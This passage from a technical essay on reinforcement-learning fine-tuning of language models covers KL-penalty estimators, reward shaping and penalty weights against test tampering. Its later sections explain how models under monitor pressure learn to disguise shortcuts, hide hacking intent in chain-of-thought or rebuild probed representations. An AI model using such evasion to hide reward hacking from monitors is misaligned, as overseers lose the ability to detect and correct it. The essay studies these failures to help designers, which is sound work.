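The two distributions have changed places. This penalty trains the policy to imitate the reference model's answers, whereas the intended one discourages answers that the reference model seldom gives. (The literature is no help with names here. Tang and Munos use "reverse KL" for the swapped divergence, and Liu and colleagues use it for the intended one, so it's safer to check the order of the arguments.)

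K3 behaves much worse as a reward penalty. Its average value is correct, so its gradients in the loss and in the reward must add up to the intended gradient. Its gradient in the reward is therefore the intended gradient minus the swapped one. If the policy has drifted to 90% unsafe answers, K3 is 5.80 for a safe answer and 1.31 for an unsafe one, because K3 is positive for departures in either direction and the safe answer is now much rarer than it was under the reference model. Subtracting K3 from the reward makes the safe answer even rarer. K1 would have given the safe answer a bonus of 2.20 and the unsafe one a penalty of 2.20.

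The average gradients below use a KL weight of 1 and, as in the tampering example, a single parameter that controls the unsafe probability $p$. A positive number means training lowers $p$.

| Estimate and placement | At 50% unsafe | At 90% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| K2 in the loss | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| K3 in the reward | 0.15 | −0.40 |

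### Two penalties, two final policies

Since K3 in the loss follows a different divergence, training settles on a different policy. For the intended penalty, the designer maximises $\sum_y\pi r-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, with a multiplier $\nu$ to keep the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives the exponential form already met:

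$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\right)-\nu=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

With the distributions swapped, the only part of the penalty that depends on the policy is $\beta\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}\log\pi$, and the same step gives

$$r(y)+\beta\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}-\nu=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\nu-r(y)}.$$

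Here $\nu$ has to exceed the highest reward, and normalisation fixes its value.

Now suppose the reward model mistakenly gives the safe answer 0.5 and the unsafe answer 1. At $\beta=0.5$, the first formula weights the safe answer by $0.9e^1=2.45$ and the unsafe one by $0.1e^2=0.74$, so 23% of answers are unsafe. In the second formula, normalisation gives $\nu=1.158$, so the unsafe share is $0.05/0.158$, or 32%.

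| KL weight | Unsafe share, intended penalty | Unsafe share, K3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 23% | 32% |
| β = 0.1 | 94% | 82% |

K3 in the loss allows more unsafe answers than the intended penalty when $\beta$ is large, and fewer when it is small. The two formulas agree at a $\beta$ of about 0.16, where roughly 73% of answers are unsafe. As $\beta$ falls below that, the share of safe answers under the intended penalty shrinks exponentially in $1/\beta$. Under the swapped penalty that K3 in the loss applies, the safe share shrinks only in proportion to $\beta$, because this penalty grows without limit as the policy's probability of giving an answer common in the reference model approaches zero. At $\beta=0.01$, the safe share is still 1.8% under the swapped penalty, compared with about two in $10^{21}$ under the intended one.

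This isn't much of an argument for K3, because a model that is unsafe 82% of the time is no more usable than one that is unsafe 94% of the time. K3 is the weaker penalty in the range a designer would want. Holding the unsafe share to 15% takes a $\beta$ of about 1.08 with the intended gradient and 1.28 with K3 in the loss, so a weight tuned under one implementation does not carry over to another.

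Some training recipes also reset the reference model to the current policy from time to time. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that training to the optimum $k$ times, with a reset before each new round, gives the same policy as a single round at $\beta/k$. In the example, five rounds at $\beta=0.5$ would take the unsafe share from 23% to 94%, even though each round has a moderate penalty. In the paper's experiments, resets and a lower $\beta$ reached similar scores from the reward model, but resets earned a significantly higher true reward. The argument about optima cannot explain this difference, so the path that training takes evidently matters too.

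### Whole responses

A real response is a sequence of tokens, and the divergence between two models over whole responses is the expected sum of their token-by-token divergences. Its gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\sum_{s\ge t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s\mid y_{<s})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s\mid y_{<s})}\right].$$

Each token is penalized for its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens. A loss that applies K2 or K3 to each token separately keeps only the term with $s=t$, so it omits the later tokens' log-ratios. The two-state example showed the same omission, which is easy to quantify here.

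Suppose the model first chooses between declining the dangerous question and discussing it, and that the policy and the reference model both choose each option half the time. If the model declines, the two continue identically. If it discusses the question, it then chooses between a safe and an unsafe answer, and the unsafe answer has a probability of 50% under the policy and 10% under the reference model. This second choice has a divergence of 0.51, so the whole response has an expected divergence of $0.51q$, where $q$ is the probability of discussing. The gradient on the first choice is $0.51\,q(1-q)=0.13$, which pushes the model towards declining. A token-level loss gives zero gradient there, because the two models assign the same probabilities to the first token.

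The equivalence between K2 in the loss and K1 in the reward also fails here. Liu and colleagues proved it by treating the whole response as one action and squaring the summed log-ratio. Most code instead squares each token's log-ratio and then sums, which loses the cross terms that link early tokens to later ones. K1 in the reward keeps these terms as long as each token's return includes the KL penalties that follow it. Tang and Munos observe that token-level K3 takes the earlier text from the policy but trains the policy to imitate the reference model on the next token, and that the result is not the gradient of any divergence between whole responses, or even part of one.

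The complete gradient is also noisier. Tang and Munos reduce the noise either by subtracting a baseline, which is the average penalty of the other responses in the batch, or by dropping the terms that attribute the penalty on earlier text to a later token. Those terms average to zero.

### How much the choice matters in practice

Tang and Munos first tested the gradients on a policy with 100 possible actions, few enough to compute the right answer exactly. Differentiating K1 made the divergence grow, apparently because the noise moved the parameters at random. When they added a reward, the correct gradient brought the policy close to the intended optimum, and closer with more samples per update. With K3 in the loss, the policy settled at the other optimum, as expected from the algebra.

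Tang and Munos then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, and plotted reward against measured divergence. K1 in the loss led to the most divergence for a given reward. K3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar results at $\beta=0.001$ and generally at other values of $\beta$. They suggest this is because the policy stayed so close to the reference model that the two directions of the divergence were almost equal.

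The result changed when the models began far apart. In a second experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one solely by minimising the divergence. Token-level K3 did little to reduce the intended divergence, while the correct token-level gradient reduced it steadily. The whole-response gradient reduced it faster, and adding the noise reduction made it faster still.

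Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, ran the most systematic comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, testing K1 and K3 each in the reward and in the loss, at $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They sampled all responses from the current policy. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer, and each response's advantage was its reward minus the average reward of the other four responses to the same problem.

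| Configuration | Correct average gradient? | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| K3 in the loss | No | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | No | Unstable at several weights |
| K3 in the reward | No | Partial or complete collapse at every weight |

With K1 in the loss, Llama became unstable at every weight except 0.1. Qwen was more stable, and at a weight of 0.05 it trained much as it would have with no KL term, as expected when the term's gradient averages zero. Training collapsed with K3 in the reward, which is not very surprising because that configuration penalises an answer for having become rare.

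Shah and colleagues then compared the two stable configurations on tests of mathematics, the subject of the training, and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which training had not covered. K1 in the reward scored higher on every test for both models. These are its average relative gains over K3 in the loss, with the Qwen figures for $\beta=0.05$:

| Model | Mathematics | College science |
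|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

Qwen gained most outside its training subject and Llama gained most within it, so the table does not show that the correct gradient helps mainly with unfamiliar questions. A further run supports the gradient explanation. Using K3 in both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient, and on Qwen at $\beta=0.1$ this also beat using K3 in the loss alone. Using K1 in both places beat it too.

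All of these scores measure accuracy. The study included no dangerous questions and no count of unsafe answers, and getting more chemistry questions right is no evidence that a model would refuse a harmful chemistry request. In both stable configurations, lower KL weights gave higher accuracy, and in a separate experiment on predicting what code would do, the best run had no KL term. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to setting the weight if the designer wants to preserve the reference model's caution, and it may even favour a weight that is too low. Finding out whether a KL term limits the spread of misaligned behaviour requires separate tests outside the training conditions.

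Liu and colleagues found a conflicting result when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with either K2 or K3 in the loss, both at $\beta=0.5$. K2 kept the policy closer to the reference model, as they had predicted, but it averaged 29.6 on mathematics tests against 31.4 for K3, and 24.5 against 25.5 on general reasoning. With no KL term, the model scored 41.4 on mathematics and 54.1 on general reasoning. K2 has the better gradient but scored slightly lower here, most likely because it was more effective at limiting how far the policy moved from the reference model.

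I think the two papers disagree less than they seem to, because both compare estimates at equal $\beta$, and different estimates with the same $\beta$ don't necessarily keep the model equally close to the reference model.

Tang and Munos instead matched the models on measured divergence, which is a fairer comparison. They found almost no difference while the policy stayed near the reference model.

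### Why K3 in the loss can still train stably

Using K3 in the loss gives the wrong gradient, but not necessarily a harmful one. Its coefficient $1-\delta$ always has the same sign as the correct coefficient $-\log\delta$, so it pushes the probability of each sampled answer in the right direction. Both coefficients are zero when the policy matches the reference model, and they are nearly equal close to that point. Shah and colleagues add that, token by token, K3 in the loss amounts to imitating the reference model on text the policy has written, which is a sensible objective in its own right.

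K3 becomes a problem once the policy has moved far from the reference model. When 99% of answers are unsafe, the correct coefficient is 2.3 for an unsafe sample and −4.5 for a safe one, but K3 gives 0.9 and −89. Its average pull back toward the reference model is strong, but about 99% of that pull comes from the 1% of samples that are safe. A batch with no safe answers gets less than half the correction K2 would give, while a single safe answer produces a very large update.

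Under the same conditions, K3 also loses the low variance it is known for. Liu and colleagues estimated the divergence between a narrow bell curve and a wide one, drawing 10,000 samples from the narrow curve in each of four runs. K1's standard deviation was about 0.7 in every run, while K3's ranged from 1.5 to 26.7.

Stable training in the mathematics experiments is therefore little evidence of how training would go in a long run where the reward steadily moves the policy away from its reference. Designers also most need to keep the policy close to its reference in that kind of run.

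### Corrections since 2025

DeepSeek, the company behind *DeepSeekMath*, has since changed the formula. Its report on a later model, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), blames plain K3 for noisy updates and unstable training when a token has become much less likely than it was under the reference model. The new version multiplies K3 by $w=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the slightly older policy that generated the samples. The weight compensates for the age of the samples, and it also repairs the gradient. Since $w$ depends on the parameters, the product rule gives

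$$\nabla_\theta(wK_3)=w\left[(\delta-1-\log\delta)+(1-\delta)\right]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta=w\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta.$$

The unwanted terms cancel, leaving the correctly weighted gradient of K2, but only if the software also differentiates $w$. If it treats $w$ as a constant, the result is again the gradient of the swapped divergence. The correction also applies to each token separately, so it still omits the effect on later tokens.

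Other projects have switched to K2. Liu and colleagues report that OpenRLHF, an open-source training library, has merged their version, and that the ProRL training method uses it along with periodic resets of the reference model. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) adopted K2 for models that do not write strictly from left to right, because K3's exponential made training unstable. On Sudoku puzzles, K2 reached a higher reward than K1 or K3. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines K3's value with K2's gradient so that the logged number and the update are both correct, but notes that K2's gradient becomes biased once the samples come from an older policy. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examine what weighting each variant needs to give the exact gradient in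 that case.

Several developers have stopped using the KL penalty. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a 2026 course on post-training, lists GLM-5 and recent Kimi models among those trained without it. TMax, a recipe for training agents to work in a terminal, sets $\beta$ to zero because its developers found that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also reports that performance on mathematics could improve with a weak penalty or none. Lambert explains this by saying that checkable rewards, such as a correct answer, are much harder to over-optimise than a learned reward model, and that agents with long sessions are affected more by drift between the policy being trained and the one generating the samples.

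Newer methods limit that second kind of drift, often by ignoring samples on which the two policies disagree too much. They can keep training stable, but the policy they compare against changes during training, so a model can move far from its original behaviour in small steps without ever triggering them. A designer who relied on the KL term to preserve a reference model's cautious behaviour would need another way to do so.

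### Checking an implementation

These errors can be detected in the gradient but not in the logged KL value, because K1 and K3 give the right divergence on average wherever they are placed. A simple test uses the safe and unsafe answers, with a one-parameter policy set to 50% unsafe and a reference model fixed at 10%. The task reward is zero, $\beta$ is 1, and any division of advantages by their standard deviation is switched off because it would change the gradient's scale. The test runs about 10,000 sampled answers through the real training code and averages the gradient of the loss.

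The result should be 0.55. The other values in the 50% column of the earlier table correspond to common mistakes. A result of 0.40 means the code differentiates plain K3, zero means it differentiates K1, and 0.15 means K3 is in the reward. A result of −0.55 suggests a sign error.

If the samples come instead from an older policy that is 30% unsafe, while the current policy stays at 50%, correctly weighted code still gives 0.55. K2 without the weight gives 0.45, and K3 with a weight that the code fails to differentiate gives 0.40. The documentation for PyTorch's K3 function similarly warns that its estimate is unbiased only if the tokens came from the distribution passed in as the sampling policy, so swapping the two arguments produces a plausible positive number that measures neither direction of the KL divergence.

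The last test uses the two-step response, in which the model first decides whether to discuss the question. Samples should again come from the current policy. The average gradient on that first decision should be 0.13, but a token-level loss will give zero. A designer may accept the missing gradient, but should know about it before relying on the penalty to discourage early choices that lead to unsafe answers.

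Shah and colleagues list the settings that select K1 in the reward, the correct configuration, for three open-source libraries, VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL. In VeRL and SkyRL, the estimate and its placement are separate options, so changing only one can produce K1 in the loss or K3 in the reward, both of which failed in their experiments.

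## Charging for unsafe behaviour in the reward

A reward penalty prevents unsafe behaviour only if it makes some safer behaviour earn more reward than the unsafe behaviour. Designers add some terms to the reward to help a policy learn faster, and these terms cancel out by the end of every attempt. A safety penalty of the same form couldn't make safer behaviour earn more, however large it was.

### The shaping theorem

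*Reward shaping* means adding extra rewards along the way to guide a policy towards a distant goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, the *potential*, which gives every state a number. A move from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

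Any policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

Adding up the extra rewards over an attempt of $T$ steps shows why. Each potential along the way enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The policy cannot affect that number, because the starting state comes before its first action.

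The general proof, which Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, sets out step by step, starts from the Bellman equation for the best achievable values:

$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then adding and subtracting $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the average, gives

$$Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[r+F(s,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}\left(Q^*(s',a')-\Phi(s')\right)\right].$$

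This is the Bellman equation for the shaped task, with $Q^*-\Phi$ in place of $Q^*$. The equation has only one solution, so $Q^*-\Phi$ is the shaped task's optimal value. Shaping subtracts the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, from the value of every action in state $s$, so the best action doesn't change.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward without this form changes the optimal policy for at least one combination of environment and base reward.

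Shaping can still make learning much easier. Klassen points out that setting $\Phi$ to the optimal value of each state would make every optimal value in the shaped task zero, so the critic would have almost nothing to learn. Nobody knows those values in advance, but a rough guess may help. One experiment used a grid in which each attempted move succeeded 80% of the time and every step gave a reward of −1. The potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, an estimate of the remaining reward. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one whose initial value estimates already include the potential, so shaping amounts to starting with a better guess.

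For language models, even the head start from shaping can disappear. Under any policy, not only the best one, shaping changes $Q$ to $Q-\Phi$ and lowers the state's average value by the same $\Phi(s)$, so exact advantages do not change. In basic GRPO without discounting, every response to a prompt starts from the same state and receives the same total shaping reward, so subtracting the group's mean removes it.

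Suppose a designer writes the penalty for tampering as a potential $\Phi$, which is −5 while the test files differ from the originals and 0 otherwise, including after the session ends. With no discounting, the edit that changes a test subtracts 5 from the reward, and the end of the session adds 5 back. Tampering still returns 1 in total, and honest work still returns 0.4 on average. The penalty might delay tampering until the critic learns that the 5 is added back, but even a penalty of 500 would leave the same optimum. If the designer forgets to add the 5 back, the code applies an ordinary penalty of 5 for ending with altered tests, and training can then make the assistant stop tampering.

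### Changing the optimum by accident

A safety penalty has to fall outside the theorem, because it is meant to change which policy is best. The designer then loses the theorem's guarantee and has to check which policy is now best.

Klassen quotes a failure reported by Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. The extra reward was a bonus for progress, but a safety penalty can contain the same error.

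Klassen gives a smaller version with numbers. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and each step in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so going forward and back gains 1. An agent that never finishes can repeat this until it has collected more than the 100 for reaching the goal. Potential-based shaping would subtract 3 for the step back, so the round trip would total −2, as it did before the bonus.

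A coding assistant could learn a similar loop if the designer gave it a bonus for restoring altered test files without an equal penalty for altering them. It could repeatedly alter a file, restore it and collect the bonus. The files would be restored by the end of each session, so a check made only then would not detect the changes.

### The price of a violation

A penalty with no loops can still be too small or too large. The earlier tampering example gave a break-even weight of 0.6, assuming that the script catches every tampered attempt and never flags an honest one. Real checks make both kinds of error. Suppose the check flags a shortcut with probability $q$ and wrongly flags honest work with probability $f$. The shortcut always passes the tests and honest work passes 40% of the time, so their expected returns are

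$$\text{shortcut: }1-\lambda q,\qquad\text{honest work: }0.4-\lambda f.$$

Honest work earns more once

$$\lambda>\frac{0.6}{q-f}.$$

If the check flags 5% of honest attempts, the break-even weight depends on the detection rate as follows:

| Chance of flagging a shortcut | Break-even weight | Honest return at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 12 | −0.20 |
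| 0.05 | None | None |

When $q$ falls to $f$, the penalty lowers the reward for both kinds of behaviour by the same amount, so the shortcut keeps its advantage of 0.6 whatever the weight. If $q$ drops below $f$, a larger weight increases that advantage.

The negative return in the table matters if the assistant can also decline the task, which has a return of zero and no risk of a flag. Honest work then has a higher return than declining only if $\lambda f<0.4$, so the weight must be below $0.4/f$, or 8. At a detection rate of 0.1, stopping the shortcut takes a weight above 8, so a penalty large enough to end the tampering will also make the assistant stop attempting repairs.

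More generally, if honest work succeeds with probability $h$, a usable weight has to satisfy

$$\frac{1-h}{q-f}<\lambda<\frac{h}{f}.$$

This range is non-empty only if $f<hq$. In the example, the check must flag shortcuts at more than 2.5 times the rate it flags honest work.

Reducing false flags mainly raises the ceiling. At a detection rate of 0.3, cutting $f$ from 0.05 to 0.01 lowers the break-even weight only from 2.4 to about 2.1, but it raises the ceiling from 8 to 40. A designer who can't catch many more shortcuts can therefore still use a larger penalty by flagging honest work less often.

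The range of weights that favours honest work is narrower for hard tasks, with a higher minimum and a lower maximum. If honest work fixes a bug only 10% of the time, with $q=0.9$ and $f=0.05$, the weight must be between 1.06 and 2. At 0.71, which was enough for the average bug, tampering has an expected reward of 0.36 and honest work only 0.06. At 2.4, both are worth less than zero, so the assistant does best by declining. Since the same weight usually applies to every task in a batch, average tampering may fall while the assistant still tampers on the hardest bugs or refuses them.

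### When a policy can avoid the check

The calculation treats $q$ as fixed, but a policy can lower it by taking the shortcut in a less obvious way. Suppose the check flags a plain shortcut 90% of the time and a disguised one 30% of the time, and both pass the tests. With $f=0.05$, the expected returns are:

| Behaviour | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shortcut | 1.00 | 0.10 | −0.80 | −1.70 |
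| Disguised shortcut | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Honest work | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

At a weight of 1, the penalty eliminates the plain shortcut, but the disguised one is now the best choice. If the assistant switches from always using the plain shortcut to always using the disguised one, the share of attempts flagged falls from 90% to 30%, even though the assistant still takes a shortcut every time.

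A weight of 3 would favour honest work in this table. But the reward for disguise, $0.6\lambda$, grows with the weight, and if a better disguise brought detection down to 5%, no weight would favour honest work. Adjusting the weight automatically does not solve this, because the adjustment responds to flagged cost, which disguise lowers.

Whether a policy learns to disguise its shortcuts depends on which behaviours it samples during training. If disguised shortcuts are very rare at the start and honest work is common, the policy may settle on honest work first. The table shows only which behaviour the reward favours once the policy has sampled all of them.

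### Penalties on written reasoning

Language models trained to reason write out their working, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A coding assistant may write there that it intends to hard-code the expected output. A second model, called a monitor, can read the chain of thought and score how suspicious it looks, and the designer can subtract that score from the reward. But the assistant can easily leave out the sentence about hard-coding and still hard-code the output.

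In March 2025 Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported an experiment that added a monitor of this kind to the reward. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) summarises the result as showing that the penalty can suppress the visible evidence faster than it suppresses the behaviour. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the same finding from the company's research, that models under direct pressure against "bad thoughts" could learn to hide their thinking while still misbehaving.

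OpenAI therefore put no direct optimisation pressure on the reasoning of those two models, so that developers could monitor it. As a result, the reasoning may include false statements or language that breaks OpenAI's safety policies, and the company advises developers to filter, moderate or summarise it before showing it to users.

Google published figures for a similar effect in October 2026. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, introduced the company's safety work on that model, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gave the details. In a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes from the report, Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training put direct pressure on the written thoughts. Three measurements changed over the run:

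| Measurement | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Frequency of wording related to hacking | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% figure measures hacking-related wording, not the number of shortcuts. If hacks increased in line with the associated solution features, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. This estimate is rough because a solution feature is not a confirmed hack, but it shows how misleading the fall in wording could be. When Google hid the thoughts in a comparable run, hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant, which supports its explanation that pressure on the thoughts caused the decline.

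A temporary improvement can be misleading too. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on short programming problems. The model saw two tests and earned the task reward for passing them. A third, hidden test showed whether it had solved the problem or only fitted the visible cases. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained it briefly on examples of test hacking so that it would try both solving the problems and fitting the visible tests.

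They then added a reward for reasoning that a monitor rated as honest. Hacking fell for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, so a run stopped at that point would have looked like a success. After that, the model learned to write reasoning that the monitor wrongly rated as honest, and it went back to hacking.

Zhou and Tao found that a model can score zero on a penalty and still hack often. They penalised an 8-billion-parameter model for committing to its final answer early in its reasoning, because the main shortcut in their programming tasks was available from the start. They trained two versions of the penalty, with three random seeds each. The median score was zero at the end of all six runs, but the share of outputs that hacked the visible test ranged from 9% to 94%. Some models had learned to begin with generic planning or filler and produce the shortcut later. With the same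 settings, changing only the seed could make the difference between little hacking and hacking in almost every output.

### Aiming the penalty at the behaviour

These results do not rule out reward penalties, because each penalty applied to a sign of the behaviour that the model could change while keeping the behaviour itself. The script that compares test files is harder to evade this way. It checks the files themselves, so $q$ stays the same if the assistant leaves its plan out of the reasoning. The assistant could still look for a shortcut that leaves the files alone, such as hard-coding the expected outputs, so the designer would need a separate check for that.

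Some pressure on reasoning may also be harmless. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* sorts rewards on written reasoning by whether they are aligned with the task reward, orthogonal to it or in conflict with it. They conflict when the model must write something to earn the task reward but loses reward for writing it. In one experiment, a length penalty pushed a model that had to track a series of coin flips towards abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with confidence. Under this framework, penalising a model for admitting to a shortcut is dangerous while the task still rewards the shortcut. Fixing the tests that reward the shortcut would remove much of the conflict without changing how the reasoning is rewarded.

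However, reasoning can become uninformative even when the reward does not penalise it. Anwar and colleagues also trained models with only the task reward in two other settings. In one, the checker for difficult mathematics problems accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. In the other, the model had to translate theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and could earn the reward by writing a trivial statement that compiled. In both settings, models learned to write plausible reasoning and then submit an answer that exploited the checker. Adding the monitor's reward made the problem worse.

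The same researchers found a way to make a monitor's reward work much better. They added a bonus for outputs that depend on the reasoning that came before them. For each output $o_i$ with reasoning $z_i$, the software computes

$$\hat I_i=\log\pi_\theta(o_i\mid z_i,x)-\log\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\pi_\theta(o_i\mid z_k,x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $z_1,\dots,z_{16}$ are the pieces of reasoning from 16 attempts at it. This estimates the *mutual information* between reasoning and output, meaning how much one reveals about the other. Suppose an output has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.05 after each of the other 15. The estimate is then 2.1, before the adjustment for length. If a hard-coded answer is equally likely after all 16 pieces of honest-looking reasoning, the estimate is zero. Clean reasoning attached to an unrelated shortcut earns no bonus.

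Adding the bonus to the task reward and the monitor's reward changed the outcome in all three settings:

| Setting | Task and monitor rewards | With the bonus added |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Hacking fell, then returned | The model unlearned hacking |
| Mathematics | Hacking grew, more slowly than with the task reward alone | Hacking never emerged |
| Lean translation | Hacking grew, more slowly than with the task reward alone | Hacking fell substantially but remained |

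The experiment supports the view that a designer can target pressure on reasoning precisely enough to reduce the behaviour. It isn't clear evidence that a penalty works, because the added term is a bonus and these comparisons always combined it with the monitor's reward. Anwar and colleagues say their methods reduce but do not eliminate hacking and disguised reasoning.

A model could also earn the bonus by copying its answer into its reasoning. To test this, the researchers trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on science questions for 500 steps. With an ordinary prompt, 3.8% of its reasoning passages contained the answer at least twice. When the model was told in the prompt that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, the figure rose to 55.1%. A judge model labelled only about 1% of attempts as explicit gaming, and the average bonus differed little between prompts.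 Still, the extra copying shows that a model can respond to a description of how its grader works.

The bonus may also reduce performance. With the ordinary prompt, the model answered 81.6% of the science questions correctly when trained with the bonus and 91.4% when trained on the task reward alone. The gap almost disappeared with the prompts that described the grader. These scores measure task performance, not safety, and the science questions included no planted shortcut that could show whether the larger model hacked less.

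## Training against a detector

A script can check whether test files have changed, but it can't detect deception or flattery. To penalise these, a designer needs a learned detector, which can be a probe that reads the model's activations or a *judge*, a separate language model that reads and scores a response. The designer can differentiate through a probe's score in the loss, subtract the score from the reward, compute the reward from a frozen copy of the model, or drop samples the detector flags. All four methods favour responses with low scores, but the model can get a low score either by behaving better or by becoming harder to detect.

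### Where the gradient flows

Let $s_\theta(\tau)$ be a probe's score for the response $\tau$. The score depends on the parameters $\theta$ because the current model produces the activations that the probe reads. The average score therefore has a gradient with two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[s_\theta(\tau)\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[s_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta s_\theta(\tau)\right].$$

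The first part changes how often the model writes each response, and the second changes the detector's score for a response while its text stays the same. A reward penalty supplies only the first part, while a loss term supplies both. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses this split to compare training methods.

*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) describes a loss term that uses only the second part. The term leaves the reinforcement-learning advantages unchanged and penalises tokens whose score exceeds a threshold. The monitor's weights are frozen, but it reads layer 11 of the model being trained, so the gradient passes through the monitor into the model. The penalty weight makes the gradients of the penalty and the reinforcement-learning loss roughly equal in size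 on a small calibration batch.

With a frozen copy, the policy writes the response and the copy then processes it. The probe takes only the copy's activations as input, so the second part of the gradient is zero, and changes inside the policy can affect the score only by changing the response. The same is true of a judge, whose only input is text. When a reward penalty uses the current model's activations, the software also leaves out the second part of the gradient, but each update still changes the parameters that produce those activations.

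Dropping a sample removes its contribution to the policy gradient. In the earlier GRPO example with four attempts at one bug, suppose the detector flags the tampered attempt and the software drops it. The honest success then gets an advantage of +1.41 and each of the two honest failures gets −0.71. The dropped attempt neither encourages nor discourages tampering, whereas a large enough penalty would discourage it. If the detector misses the tampering, training reinforces it as if there were no detector.

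| Use of the detector | What the gradient changes | Cheapest way to a lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the loss | The activations behind a given text | Represent the same behaviour differently |
| Score in the reward, current model | The probability of each response | Write responses that score lower, while activations may also drift |
| Score in the reward, frozen copy or judge | The probability of each response | Write responses that score lower |
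| Flagged samples dropped | The probability of unflagged responses | Favour whatever the detector misses |

### Why a loss term can change the representation

Suppose two internal signals, $a$ and $b$, each make the coding assistant more likely to tamper. The log-odds of tampering are $a+b-3$, and both signals start at 2, so the assistant tampers 73% of the time. The probe reads only $a$, which was enough to identify tampering when the designer trained the probe.

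A loss term on the probe's score pushes $a$ down to 0, and tampering falls to 27%. But tampering still earns more task reward, so training can raise $b$ to 4. Tampering then returns to 73%, while the probe's score stays at 0. This only requires adjusting two signals slightly, whereas learning to repair difficult bugs may require changes throughout the network.

Fel and colleagues prove a similar result for a two-layer linear model. An encoder turns the input into activations, a fixed projection $P$ removes the direction that carries an unwanted feature, and a readout $w$ makes the prediction. The old encoding of the feature receives no gradient after that, but training starts to build a new one immediately. With squared loss, it grows at an initial rate of about

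$$\lVert Pw\rVert\,\beta_\bullet,$$

where $\beta_\bullet$ is the feature's coefficient in the best linear predictor of the target. If the feature does not help with the task, this rate is zero. The pressure to rebuild it therefore comes from the task, which still benefits from the feature.

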